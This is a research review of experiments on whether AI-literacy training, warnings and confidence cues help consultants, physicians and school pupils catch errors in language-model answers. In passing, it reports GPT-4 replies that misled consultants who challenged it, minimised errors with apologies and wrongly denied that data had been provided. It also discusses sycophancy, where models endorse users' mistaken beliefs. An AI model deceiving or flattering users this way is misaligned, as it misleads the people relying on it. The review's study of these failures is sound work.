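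In one task, participants had to find errors in the statistical reasoning of a plan for predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage. The plan was presented as possible AI output. On a one-point scale, the ChatGPT group scored 0.39 higher than the control group, which averaged 0.42 below the benchmark. An AI tool can therefore make people much better at finding mistakes in AI output, even in a field they don't know well.

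Unlike in the Kleding case, though, people were told to look for errors, so they did not have to become suspicious on their own, and the plan was not an answer to a question they had asked the AI. The result also doesn't show what the training contributed, because only the ChatGPT group learned prompting, and most of their help could have come from ChatGPT rather than the training.

After the tasks, participants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer each of seven questions correctly. The ChatGPT group did worse at this than the control group, although the researchers had expected it to do better because its members had just spent up to three hours using the tool. GPT-4 almost always got four of the questions wrong, including one that asked for the best next move in a game of tic-tac-toe. The control group put its chance of success on those four at about 70% on average, and the ChatGPT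 group put it at about 77%. For the three questions that GPT-4 usually answered correctly, the averages were about 74% and 77%.

The control group was thus slightly more confident in GPT-4 on the questions GPT-4 could answer than on those it couldn't, while the ChatGPT group was about equally confident on both. Seven questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of training from that of access. Still, prompt training and an afternoon's use did not teach these people where the model fails.

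It is less clear whether this overconfidence did any harm. People who had overrated GPT-4 before the experiment gained somewhat less from using the model on the statistics task, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Wiles and colleagues found no significant difference on the other two tasks.

The same experiment included a task that ChatGPT handled badly. Participants had to build a model of how predictable football results were, and anyone who pasted in the whole task was likely to get a response that got the task's goal wrong. In *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) report that people with ChatGPT were more likely to go wrong than people without it, although the ChatGPT group still scored higher on average. They warn that workers who know too little to supervise the tool will miss even obvious errors.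 Using ChatGPT did not supply that knowledge, as its users did no better overall than the control group on a later test without it.

A third study looked at what consultants wrote to GPT-4 when they doubted it. The 72 consultants whose chats Walsh describes were choosing between a fictitious company's clothing brands, as in the 2023 case. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study had 244 consultants, which equals the combined size of the two GPT-4 groups.

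If they are the same people, and the 72 were the only ones who challenged GPT-4 in the chat, about 30% did so. Yet 159 of the 244 chose the right brand. Even if all 72 challengers were among them, the other 87 got the right answer without challenging GPT-4 there. Some of them may have read the interviews carefully.

Consultants who challenged GPT-4 could get replies that were misleading as well as persistent. Walsh reports that some replies contained apologies that treated the errors as minor, and that one said the user did not seem to have provided any financial data. The researchers recommend training staff to recognize such tactics, but Walsh cites no test of that training. Walsh also does not compare consultants who had taken the 2023 lesson with those who had not, so the account does not show whether the lesson changed how they checked GPT-4's answers.

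Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, doubts that the case in this study has a correct answer. If he is right, the 2023 results are also in doubt, because consultants who agreed with GPT-4 would have disagreed with the graders without being wrong. But 84.5% of the people who worked alone chose the same brand out of three, which would be surprising if the choice were a matter of taste. They might agree partly because they work for the same firm, which uses similar cases in its job interviews.

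### Few comparable experiments elsewhere

Few workplace experiments appear to have randomly assigned training and then given people tasks the AI gets wrong, apart from work with trained doctors. The closest recent example varied the training but measured the quality and number of documents people produced, not whether they caught errors. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Training people to treat AI as a thought partner was associated with higher-quality documents from individuals at the top of the range. A fixed procedure that required pairs to use the AI together was associated with lower quality and far fewer documents.

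These results cover the quality and number of documents people produced. An employee might write a better document after training because they caught more of the AI's mistakes or because they got a better first draft from it. The Kleding memos are a reason for caution about treating quality as a sign of accuracy, since the group with the highest coherence ratings also had the most wrong answers.

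Other large experiments varied access to AI instead of training. *The Cybernetic Teammate* compared individuals and teams at Procter & Gamble, with and without AI. According to Gradient Flow's *New Data Reveals Why Most Gen-AI Pilots Fail*, the 776 participants received an hour of prompt training before they started. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show what effect the training had.

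In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. Those with the model did better on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill in interacting with AI predicted who gained most, while prior knowledge and grades did not. This skill might be teachable, but Anand and Idan did not randomly assign anyone to learn it, and people who already have it may differ from others in ways a course would not change.

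## Trials with doctors trained in using AI

The BCG consultants had about half an hour of training, which may be too little. Researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, have since run three randomised trials with doctors who had taken much longer courses, and whose medical degrees should have helped them check the AI's answers. In one trial, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI literacy training diagnosed written cases with optional advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The doctors whose advice contained planted errors scored clearly lower than those whose advice did not.

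Every doctor in the three trials had taken a course beforehand, so none of the trials measured the course's effect. A few other experiments randomly assigned health professionals or students to receive some teaching, but the teaching was only a video or a one-line warning.

### Planted errors in three cases out of six

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran the trial from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors' training had covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes for six cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference sources if they wished. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of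 the six cases.

The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, doctors list three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one, and suggest up to three next steps. Graders award points for each part without knowing which advice the doctor received.

| | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
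|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three cases and is twice as large there, about 29 points for the top diagnosis before adjustment. If the two sets of cases were also equally hard, the doctors still got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

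So the doctors did not just copy GPT-4o's output. But according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those who avoided the errors may never have seen them.

The trial shows that, even after 20 hours of training, these doctors did not catch and correct every planted error. If they had, the two groups would have scored about the same.

### Two missing comparison groups

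The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. The trained doctors lost 29 points on the flawed cases. If untrained doctors would have lost 40, the course prevented more than a quarter of the harm. If they would have lost 29, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 20, it did damage. The results fit all three possibilities equally well, but some readers have drawn a much stronger conclusion. Patel, who writes the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, declares that "This isn't an education problem" and takes the data to refute the idea that doctors trained to use AI critically will catch its errors.

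Adding two untrained groups of the same size would have helped, but the trial might still have been too small to detect an effect of training. Judging by the width of the trial's confidence interval, 88 doctors would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the course shrank the 14-point gap by about 11 or 12 points. If the course halved the gap, the same chance of detecting the effect would require roughly 240 doctors. A trial that gave every doctor flawed advice in half the cases and randomly assigned only the training would need fewer doctors.

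Patel also attributes the 14-point drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI. The trial did not include doctors working without it, which makes the drop harder to interpret. A doctor who recognises that a recommendation is wrong still has to diagnose the case alone. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 62% of such cases alone and 90% with sound advice. If this doctor recognises and ignores every flawed recommendation, the score on those cases is 62%, about what the trial found, without any over-reliance.

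Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences planned to treat a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the gap combines the harm from believing wrong advice with the loss of the help correct advice would have given. The doctors' written answers could separate the two, because doctors misled by the advice would tend to repeat the planted error.

### What GPT-4o was worth to trained doctors

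An earlier trial by the same team included doctors without AI but had no planted errors. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors trained in AI, including language models, could use conventional resources, and a random half could also use GPT-4o. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

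This makes it more plausible that lost help explains much of the gap in the planted-error trial. By the same estimate as before, doctors in that trial scored about 62% for reasoning on the flawed cases, well above the 42.6% that doctors without GPT-4o scored in this one. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that flawed advice is better than none.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so on these cases the trained doctors would have done better on average by submitting its answers. They may have relied on it too little, written worse prompts than the researchers did, or left out parts of a good answer. Whatever the cause, a course that only made them more suspicious of GPT-4o could easily have lowered their scores.

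The benefit was much larger than in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial in which access to a language model did not significantly help 50 doctors. The training may explain the difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) suggests that the benefits may be stronger when doctors get AI literacy training along with the tool.

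The scores suggest a different explanation. In the 2024 trial, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Doctors with a model did about equally well in the two trials, but those without one scored far lower in the Lahore trial, at 43%. Training in the use of language models can hardly explain a low score among doctors who weren't using one. The Lahore doctors may have gained more because they had more room to improve, perhaps because their cases were harder.

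### Confidence signals beside each recommendation

In the Lahore researchers' third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 trained doctors worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations were flawed in three cases for everyone, and a random half of the doctors also saw two cues meant to help them at the moment of decision. Participants needed at least 10 hours of AI training, with hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content, according to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences.

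One cue was a figure for ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical datasets, shown at the top of the panel. The other was a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. To produce it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that figure but below 100%.
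- Green meant that all three models had given 100%.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 70, 85 and 95 would average about 83 and turn the light red. Ratings of 95, 98 and 98 would average 97 and turn it only orange. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). Both groups had the same flawed recommendations, so this difference measures the effect of the cues, whereas the planted-error trial could not measure the effect of training. The interval is wide, and the true benefit could be quite small.

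General wariness would not obviously produce such a gain, because half the recommendations were sound and doctors who became readier to reject all of them would have risked losing points on those. More likely, the doctors and the lights together separated sound recommendations from faulty ones better than the doctors did alone. The doctors' own ability to do this may not have improved, since a red light is a second opinion from three AI models about one particular answer. A doctor who learns to look for it may be no better at catching errors when it is missing.

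The trial may also overstate how well the lights work, because the researchers wrote the errors. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and it could well give low marks to a recommendation it would never have made. When a model makes its own mistake, it may be confident in it, and the other two models may make the same mistake. If the light then turned orange or green, doctors could be worse off than with no light.

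The doctors who saw the cues saw both the lights and the accuracy figure, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. It also can't show whether untrained doctors would have gained as much. It does show that the cues helped these doctors even after at least 10 hours of training.

### Experiments that randomly assigned the teaching

The nearest thing to a randomised trial of teaching about AI errors in medicine is a pilot study with radiologists. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists graded 15 mammograms, scoring each breast from 1 to 5 on the standard BI-RADS scale. They believed the suggested scores came from a real AI, but the researchers had prepared them and made 8 of the 30 wrong, six by one point and two by two points.

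In one part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to watch a video on the pitfalls and limitations of AI in medicine, a video on its effectiveness and potential, a video covering both, or no video. The four groups did not differ significantly in their diagnostic errors.

This is weak evidence against teaching. The study split its 92 radiologists into seven groups because it also compared ways of explaining the AI's suggestions. If the split was even, each group had only about 13 people, so a modest benefit would have been very hard to detect. The videos also covered AI in general, not the kinds of mammogram that this tool misread. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that general attitudes may matter little compared with the images, heatmaps and suggestions in front of the radiologist.

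The radiologists had room to improve. Across the whole study, they gave the right score 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Combined with the reported shares of agreement and disagreement, these figures imply that they departed from about 36% of the wrong suggestions and 22% of the right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.4, close to the figure from the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. The d′ is approximate because the radiologists didn't open the AI's suggestion for about one mammogram in six.

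When doctors left the AI's wrong suggestions unopened, they graded the mammograms correctly 61% of the time. The wrong suggestions therefore probably misled them, although the mammograms they graded without looking at the AI may have been easier.

A warning was no more effective than the videos. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. They then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. A random half also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

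Students rarely changed their minds even without a warning, so a warning could not have reduced this much. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about half to two and a half times the odds of changing. The researchers made every case fit both diagnoses, so neither answer was plainly wrong. The experiment can therefore show whether a warning shifts the criterion, but not whether it helps students catch errors.

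The closest experiment in pharmacy varied the AI tool rather than the pharmacists' training. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* compared two displays, one of which showed how uncertain the AI was, for pharmacists checking that prescriptions had been filled with the right medicine.

Full courses for doctors and students exist, but the studies of them lack an untaught group for comparison. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The ranking became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students did not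 seem to know when it had made their rankings worse. Because all the students heard the lecture, the study can't show whether it prevented some errors.

In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* (2026), 139 students in Taiwan rated their own AI literacy higher after a three-hour workshop that included practice in verifying AI output, but the study did not test whether they caught more errors. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested participants before and after a course and found higher scores on clinical decisions afterward. However, participants used AI in the second test, so the gain could have come from the tool. They were also volunteers, and the results include only those who finished both tests.

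Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, argue that telling students to "double-check" is too vague to teach. They cite a study in which trainee general practitioners were only 55% accurate at identifying hallucinations constructed by researchers. In their proposed method, students split an AI answer into separate claims, decide what evidence each one needs, match the effort of checking to the harm an error could do, inspect the evidence, and record a decision. For instance, a recommendation to start a drug today might rest on claims about a guideline, kidney function and the patient, each of which needs a different source. Colson and Ballard present this as a proposal, not a tested course, but they supply practice cases with answer keys that a trial could use.

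## Short lessons on how language models work and fail

Unlike the trials with trained doctors, two experiments in schools included an untaught group for comparison, but the teaching was much shorter. In Estonia, pupils who spent about four minutes reading a text about ChatGPT later rejected more of its right answers. It is unclear whether they also rejected more of its wrong ones. In France, pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with guided practice used a chatbot more carefully two days later, but most of the measured improvement was in questioning the chatbot rather than judging its answers.

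### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 pupils in their last year of school. The pupils tried eight maths puzzles meant for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and half of the answers were wrong. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they rejected it, they chose from four other options.

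The researchers randomly assigned 19 pupils to read the full lesson and 17 to read only its opening, which described what ChatGPT is and why it is useful. The full lesson then explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and covered how to write prompts, what ChatGPT gets wrong and how to check its answers. It included screenshots of real mistakes, such as a description of the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson as a wrestler. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full lesson and 0.9 minutes on the short text.

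| | Short text | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right decisions to accept or reject | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| d′, from the group averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c, from the group averages | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The increase in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the decrease in over-reliance was not. The last three rows follow from the first two by the formulas given earlier.

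On these figures, the lesson made pupils more likely to reject answers but no better at choosing which to reject. The taught pupils rejected 36.8% of right answers and caught 51% of wrong ones. The untaught pupils' d′ of 0.73 implies that they would have caught about 65% of wrong answers if they had only become more suspicious, enough to reject the same share of right ones.

The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages. Each pupil judged only four right and four wrong answers, too few to give a useful individual d′. The gap of 0.36 between the groups is about as large as its standard error, on a rough calculation that treats a pupil's hit rate and false-alarm rate as unrelated, so the lesson may not have harmed discrimination.

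The result for over-reliance is just as uncertain. The lesson group accepted 7.2 percentage points fewer wrong answers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit from the four-minute text. It would have needed about 260 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point fall. Puppart and Aru acknowledge that the sample was small but suspect that a larger one would not reveal a large effect.

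Even the clearer result, the rise in under-reliance, has an interval from 2 to 33 points. It also depends heavily on two puzzles, which account for 31 of the 41 times that pupils in either group rejected a right answer.

### Why the text might have made pupils reject right answers

The lesson warned that ChatGPT sometimes gets even simple problems wrong when they require mathematical or logical reasoning, and that its mistakes can appear unpredictably. All eight puzzles required this kind of reasoning, so a pupil who believed the lesson had as much reason to doubt the four right answers as the four wrong ones.

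The lesson taught pupils to check answers by asking the same question several times in different words, asking for the reasoning, and verifying facts elsewhere. But in the experiment the pupils were looking at a screenshot, so they could not question ChatGPT, and a web search is not much help with a new logic puzzle. They could only follow ChatGPT's working or solve the puzzle themselves.

Many apparently did neither successfully. One wrong answer came from a calculation where an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted it. Another gave someone's age as six when the only possible ages were 3, 8, 12 and 14, and 21 pupils accepted it. Pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times in all, but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), when guessing among four options would give 25%. Most of these rejections can't have come from solving the puzzle correctly, though a pupil might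 have spotted a flaw in ChatGPT's working without knowing how to fix it.

Some pupils may also have rejected an answer without thinking it was wrong. The lesson ended with the message that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking", and a pupil who took this seriously might have preferred to do the puzzle alone. If ChatGPT was right, the experiment counted that choice as under-reliance.

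Seeing ChatGPT's flaws may have given pupils a general aversion to its answers, which is still a plausible explanation for the 18-point rise in under-reliance. Puppart and Aru thought this a poor fit because such an aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall in their sample, and the interval for that change easily includes a fall of 18 points.

They also link over-reliance to fast thinking, because pupils who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them. But pupils who took longer over right answers also rejected more of those. Slower pupils may have been readier to reject everything, or pupils who chose to work on a puzzle themselves may have needed more time. The lesson did not slow pupils down on average. Those who were taught took 1.56 minutes per decision, compared with 1.64 for the others.

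The pupils had little incentive to slow down. The researchers entered every participant in a lottery for bookshop gift cards, so a pupil who accepted every answer had the same chance of winning as one who checked them all. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, the loss from missing an error was close to zero. A lesson might help more where mistakes have consequences.

Two features of the design could have distorted the comparison. The researchers excluded five pupils who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. This removed careless readers from only the taught group, which probably made the lesson look better. The other group's short text only praised ChatGPT and may have made pupils more accepting than they would have been with no text, so part of the difference in both rates could come from the praise.

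Short materials can change how people see a model. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched short videos presenting language models as companions credited them with more mental capacities than people who saw other videos or none. The videos' effects on how much people relied on the models' answers were less straightforward.

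### Two hours with guided practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the French workshop, which was for 13- to 15-year-olds. It began with how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer may still be a bad one. The class then discussed common problems in AI answers. Next, small groups received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary. The exercises avoided the science problems that pupils would face in the test.

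Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended each worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the necessary details, while the other three left out something important and tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. Nobody told the pupils that some prompts were incomplete. For each problem, they used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

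| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up asked after accepting a weak prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final answers (score out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The difference for weak prompts was statistically significant (p = 0.022) and the difference for good prompts was not. But there is only weak evidence that the first difference is larger than the second (p = 0.228), which is the right test of whether the workshop improved discrimination. Clerc and colleagues also calculated a d′ for telling good prompts from weak ones, which was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it. That difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.150).

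This d′ concerns prompts, and noticing that a prompt lacks a detail is a different skill from catching an AI error. It is useful because pupils can rewrite the prompt and prevent a poor answer. Asking follow-up questions is closer to error detection, because a pupil who asks one may have noticed that something is missing. But the workshop had told pupils to continue the conversation when an answer fell short, so some may have asked out of habit. The study did not collect the chats, so it can't show what they asked.

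The most relevant measure is how pupils judged the chatbot's answers. Both groups more often judged an answer correct when it came from a good prompt than from a weak one, but the odds ratio for this difference was about two and a half times as large in the workshop group (p = 0.012). This is the best sign in any of these experiments that a lesson on language models helped people tell good answers from bad.

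This evidence is still indirect, because the researchers used prompt quality as a proxy for answer quality, after checking that weak prompts generally produced poor answers. A poor answer might be vague or off-topic without containing anything false. It is easier to see that an answer doesn't address the question than to see that a confident, complete answer is wrong.

The analysis also covers only cases where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. Pupils in the workshop group accepted fewer of the weak prompts, so the groups being compared were no longer similar, even if they had been at the start. If the most alert workshop pupils had already rewritten their weak prompts, the analysis leaves them out and understates the benefit. But some workshop pupils might have accepted a prompt they knew was weak because they planned to follow up, which would make the workshop look better on both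 judgements and follow-ups.

### How far to trust the French comparison

Timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. They gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but Clerc and colleagues say they can't rule out other differences, including ability in science. Their analysis accounts for each pupil doing several problems but not for classmates sharing teachers and lessons, so the p-values are probably too small.

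Absences may also have skewed the results. Because of scheduling at the end of the school year, 27 pupils who had taken the workshop missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than the rest, their absence made the workshop group's results look better. Even if all 27 had accepted every weak prompt, the workshop group's acceptance rate would have been about 64%, slightly below the other group's 66.7%. The absences therefore can't explain all of that difference, but they could explain most of it. The gap in final scores would disappear if the absent pupils had averaged 7.2 out of 20, well below the 11.4 averaged by those who came.

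The control pupils had no substitute lesson, either. Workshop pupils had spent two hours learning how to question a chatbot, so they could easily have guessed what was expected of them two days later. The researchers in Estonia, by contrast, told participants that the experiment was about motivation in solving maths puzzles, and they gave both groups something to read about ChatGPT.

One finding suggests that the workshop taught more than suspicion. Pupils who had not attended scored 4.3 points lower, out of 20, when they replaced a good prompt than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher. Both figures compare the same pupil's scores on different problems, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.009). Rejecting something good does less harm when the user can produce a decent replacement, and an employer might care about that ability as much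 as about the false-alarm rate.

Clerc and colleagues suspect that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed, the last of the four steps described earlier. Workshop pupils who were better at telling good prompts from weak ones wrote better final answers, while this link was not reliable among the other pupils. However, the difference between the two links was not significant (p = 0.072), so the idea still needs to be tested directly.

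### Prompts that stop a model from agreeing

Language models tend to go along with what a user believes even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If someone asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken plan, it may supply reasons in the plan's favour. The resulting error is hard to catch because the user already believes it. Bo and colleagues had to leave this kind of error out of their reliance figures because the user's first answer and the AI's advice are the same.

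In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether training could help 60 adults who had little experience with chatbots and an average age of 50. Participants ranked items by importance in imagined survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking, which the researchers compared with one made by experts. Participants did this twice before the training and twice after it.

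All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for agreement from the AI and for their own biases. They also learned five techniques for avoiding sycophancy, such as keeping their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

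Users' mistakes did carry over into the advice. A participant's first ranking contained, on average, 2.2 items that the experts said did not belong there, and each additional one was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in GPT-4o's recommendation. The more of the user's wrong items GPT-4o repeated, the worse the final ranking tended to be. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that this repetition need not be sycophancy, as a model may simply be more likely to reuse whatever is already in the conversation.

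After users were trained on sycophancy, GPT-4o was less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position as the user had. The odds fell by about three-quarters relative to the change in the other group (95% confidence interval 27% to 91%). But GPT-4o was not significantly less likely to include the wrong item somewhere in its list (p = 0.71). On a related measure, the sycophancy group started with more agreement between user and AI, so some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean.

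Neither kind of training significantly improved participants' final rankings. The researchers describe the reduced copying as better AI advice. That is partly fair, but they report no significant effect of the training on how closely the advice as a whole matched the experts' ranking. For example, an AI might move a wrong item from second place to fourth but still recommend it.

Even a clear improvement in the advice would not have shown that users had become better at catching errors. Suppose an AI gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and a user rejects half of them, so ten get through. If better prompts reduce the wrong answers to ten, only five get through, even though the user still rejects only half. An employer would benefit from the change, but the user would need just as much help catching the remaining errors. The experiment compared users' final rankings with the experts', but did not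 report how often users rejected wrong suggestions from GPT-4o or accepted right ones.

Its comparison also provides little evidence about general lessons on AI, because both groups watched the general video. The groups differed only in the sycophancy techniques and the general prompting advice.

### Earlier lessons that seemed to work

An earlier short lesson looked more promising. Morrill and Noetel (2023) tested a five-minute text on AI literacy, and according to Puppart and Aru it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. If both fell, d′ must have risen, meaning that people got better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Teaching is supposed to reduce both kinds of error, but none of the later experiments produced that pattern.

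Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, had also found benefits from lessons on machine learning, the broader set of methods by which computers learn patterns from data. But *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a later paper on second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, observes that lessons in AI literacy have succeeded only for people with certain characteristics. An average over everyone who takes a course could therefore hide a gain for some.

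### Length, practice, task or type of AI?

The Estonian experiment doesn't contradict the earlier successes in reducing over-reliance, because its results can't rule out a large fall. The studies conflict over right answers, which Morrill and Noetel's readers rejected less often after the lesson and the Estonian pupils rejected more often.

Length can hardly explain that, because both texts took about five minutes to read. The French workshop might have done better than the Estonian text because it was longer, but the two differed in so many other ways that we can't assume length was the reason.

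Feeling better informed doesn't seem to matter much either. The Estonian pupils who read the full lesson rated themselves as knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, though not about its limitations, which they may have known already. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model in training also reported higher AI literacy than a control group (an average score of 55.2 against 51.4), but that experiment studied resistance to persuasion and did not test whether they caught errors. In the French study, pupils' answers to the questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with their final scores (r = 0.01).

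The type of AI is a more plausible explanation. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Unlike a system that only outputs a prediction, ChatGPT gives several lines of confident working, which can persuade the user. A prediction system's failures can also be easier to describe. In a separate 2021 study, Chiang and Yin told people that an AI performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before, and over-reliance fell. People who can recognise unfamiliar data then know when to be careful. The Estonian lesson could not give people a similar way to predict ChatGPT's mistakes in maths puzzles.

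Guided practice probably helps too, but the evidence for it comes from a single school. The BCG consultants had also practised with GPT-4, but they did no better than untrained colleagues on the case it got wrong. The French pupils had a more specific exercise, in which they had to predict whether a prompt would work and then check. This resembles the practice with feedback that other researchers have tested on its own.

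The task may matter most. A French pupil could find the missing detail in a weak prompt by comparing it with the exercise sheet, which takes care but little knowledge of science. An Estonian pupil had to follow a chain of reasoning. In one puzzle, a man believes that his clock is five minutes fast and thinks the time is 12:00, so his clock must show 12:05. ChatGPT said the clock showed 11:55 and based the rest of its answer on that. Half the pupils accepted the answer, and only one of the 18 who rejected it found the right time. Another reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes would not have made this puzzle easier.

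If that is the reason, two hours of practice in prompting would help little with the Estonian puzzles, and a four-minute text might be enough to get French pupils to compare a prompt with the sheet. A school could test this by randomly assigning pupils to reading or guided practice of equal length, then giving all of them both kinds of problem, with a mix of right and wrong answers for each kind.

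## Warnings and stated error rates

In one set of experiments, people who read a warning about AI errors generally followed fewer wrong suggestions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. But the task was easy enough to check each suggestion at a glance. On harder tasks, warnings have mostly made little difference, and the one clear exception is based on two test questions.

### A task that anyone can check

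In three experiments by Vicente and Matute, participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Participants first had to show they could do this in practice rounds. A simulated AI then suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. After that, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI.

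The first experiment had 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. The second and third experiments had 198 and 243 participants recruited online and tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased or mistaken.

There were only two possible diagnoses, so a participant who misclassified a sample had either followed a wrong suggestion or rejected a right one. The published error rates therefore show how participants responded to both kinds of suggestion.

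| Experiment and message | People | Wrong suggestions followed | Right suggestions rejected on similar samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no figure | 59 | 29% | 5% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 6% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 6% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 6% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 3% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 5% |

The last column covers samples with the colours in the opposite proportion, which look about as hard as the ones the AI got wrong. On easier samples, every group accepted about 99% or more of the AI's correct suggestions.

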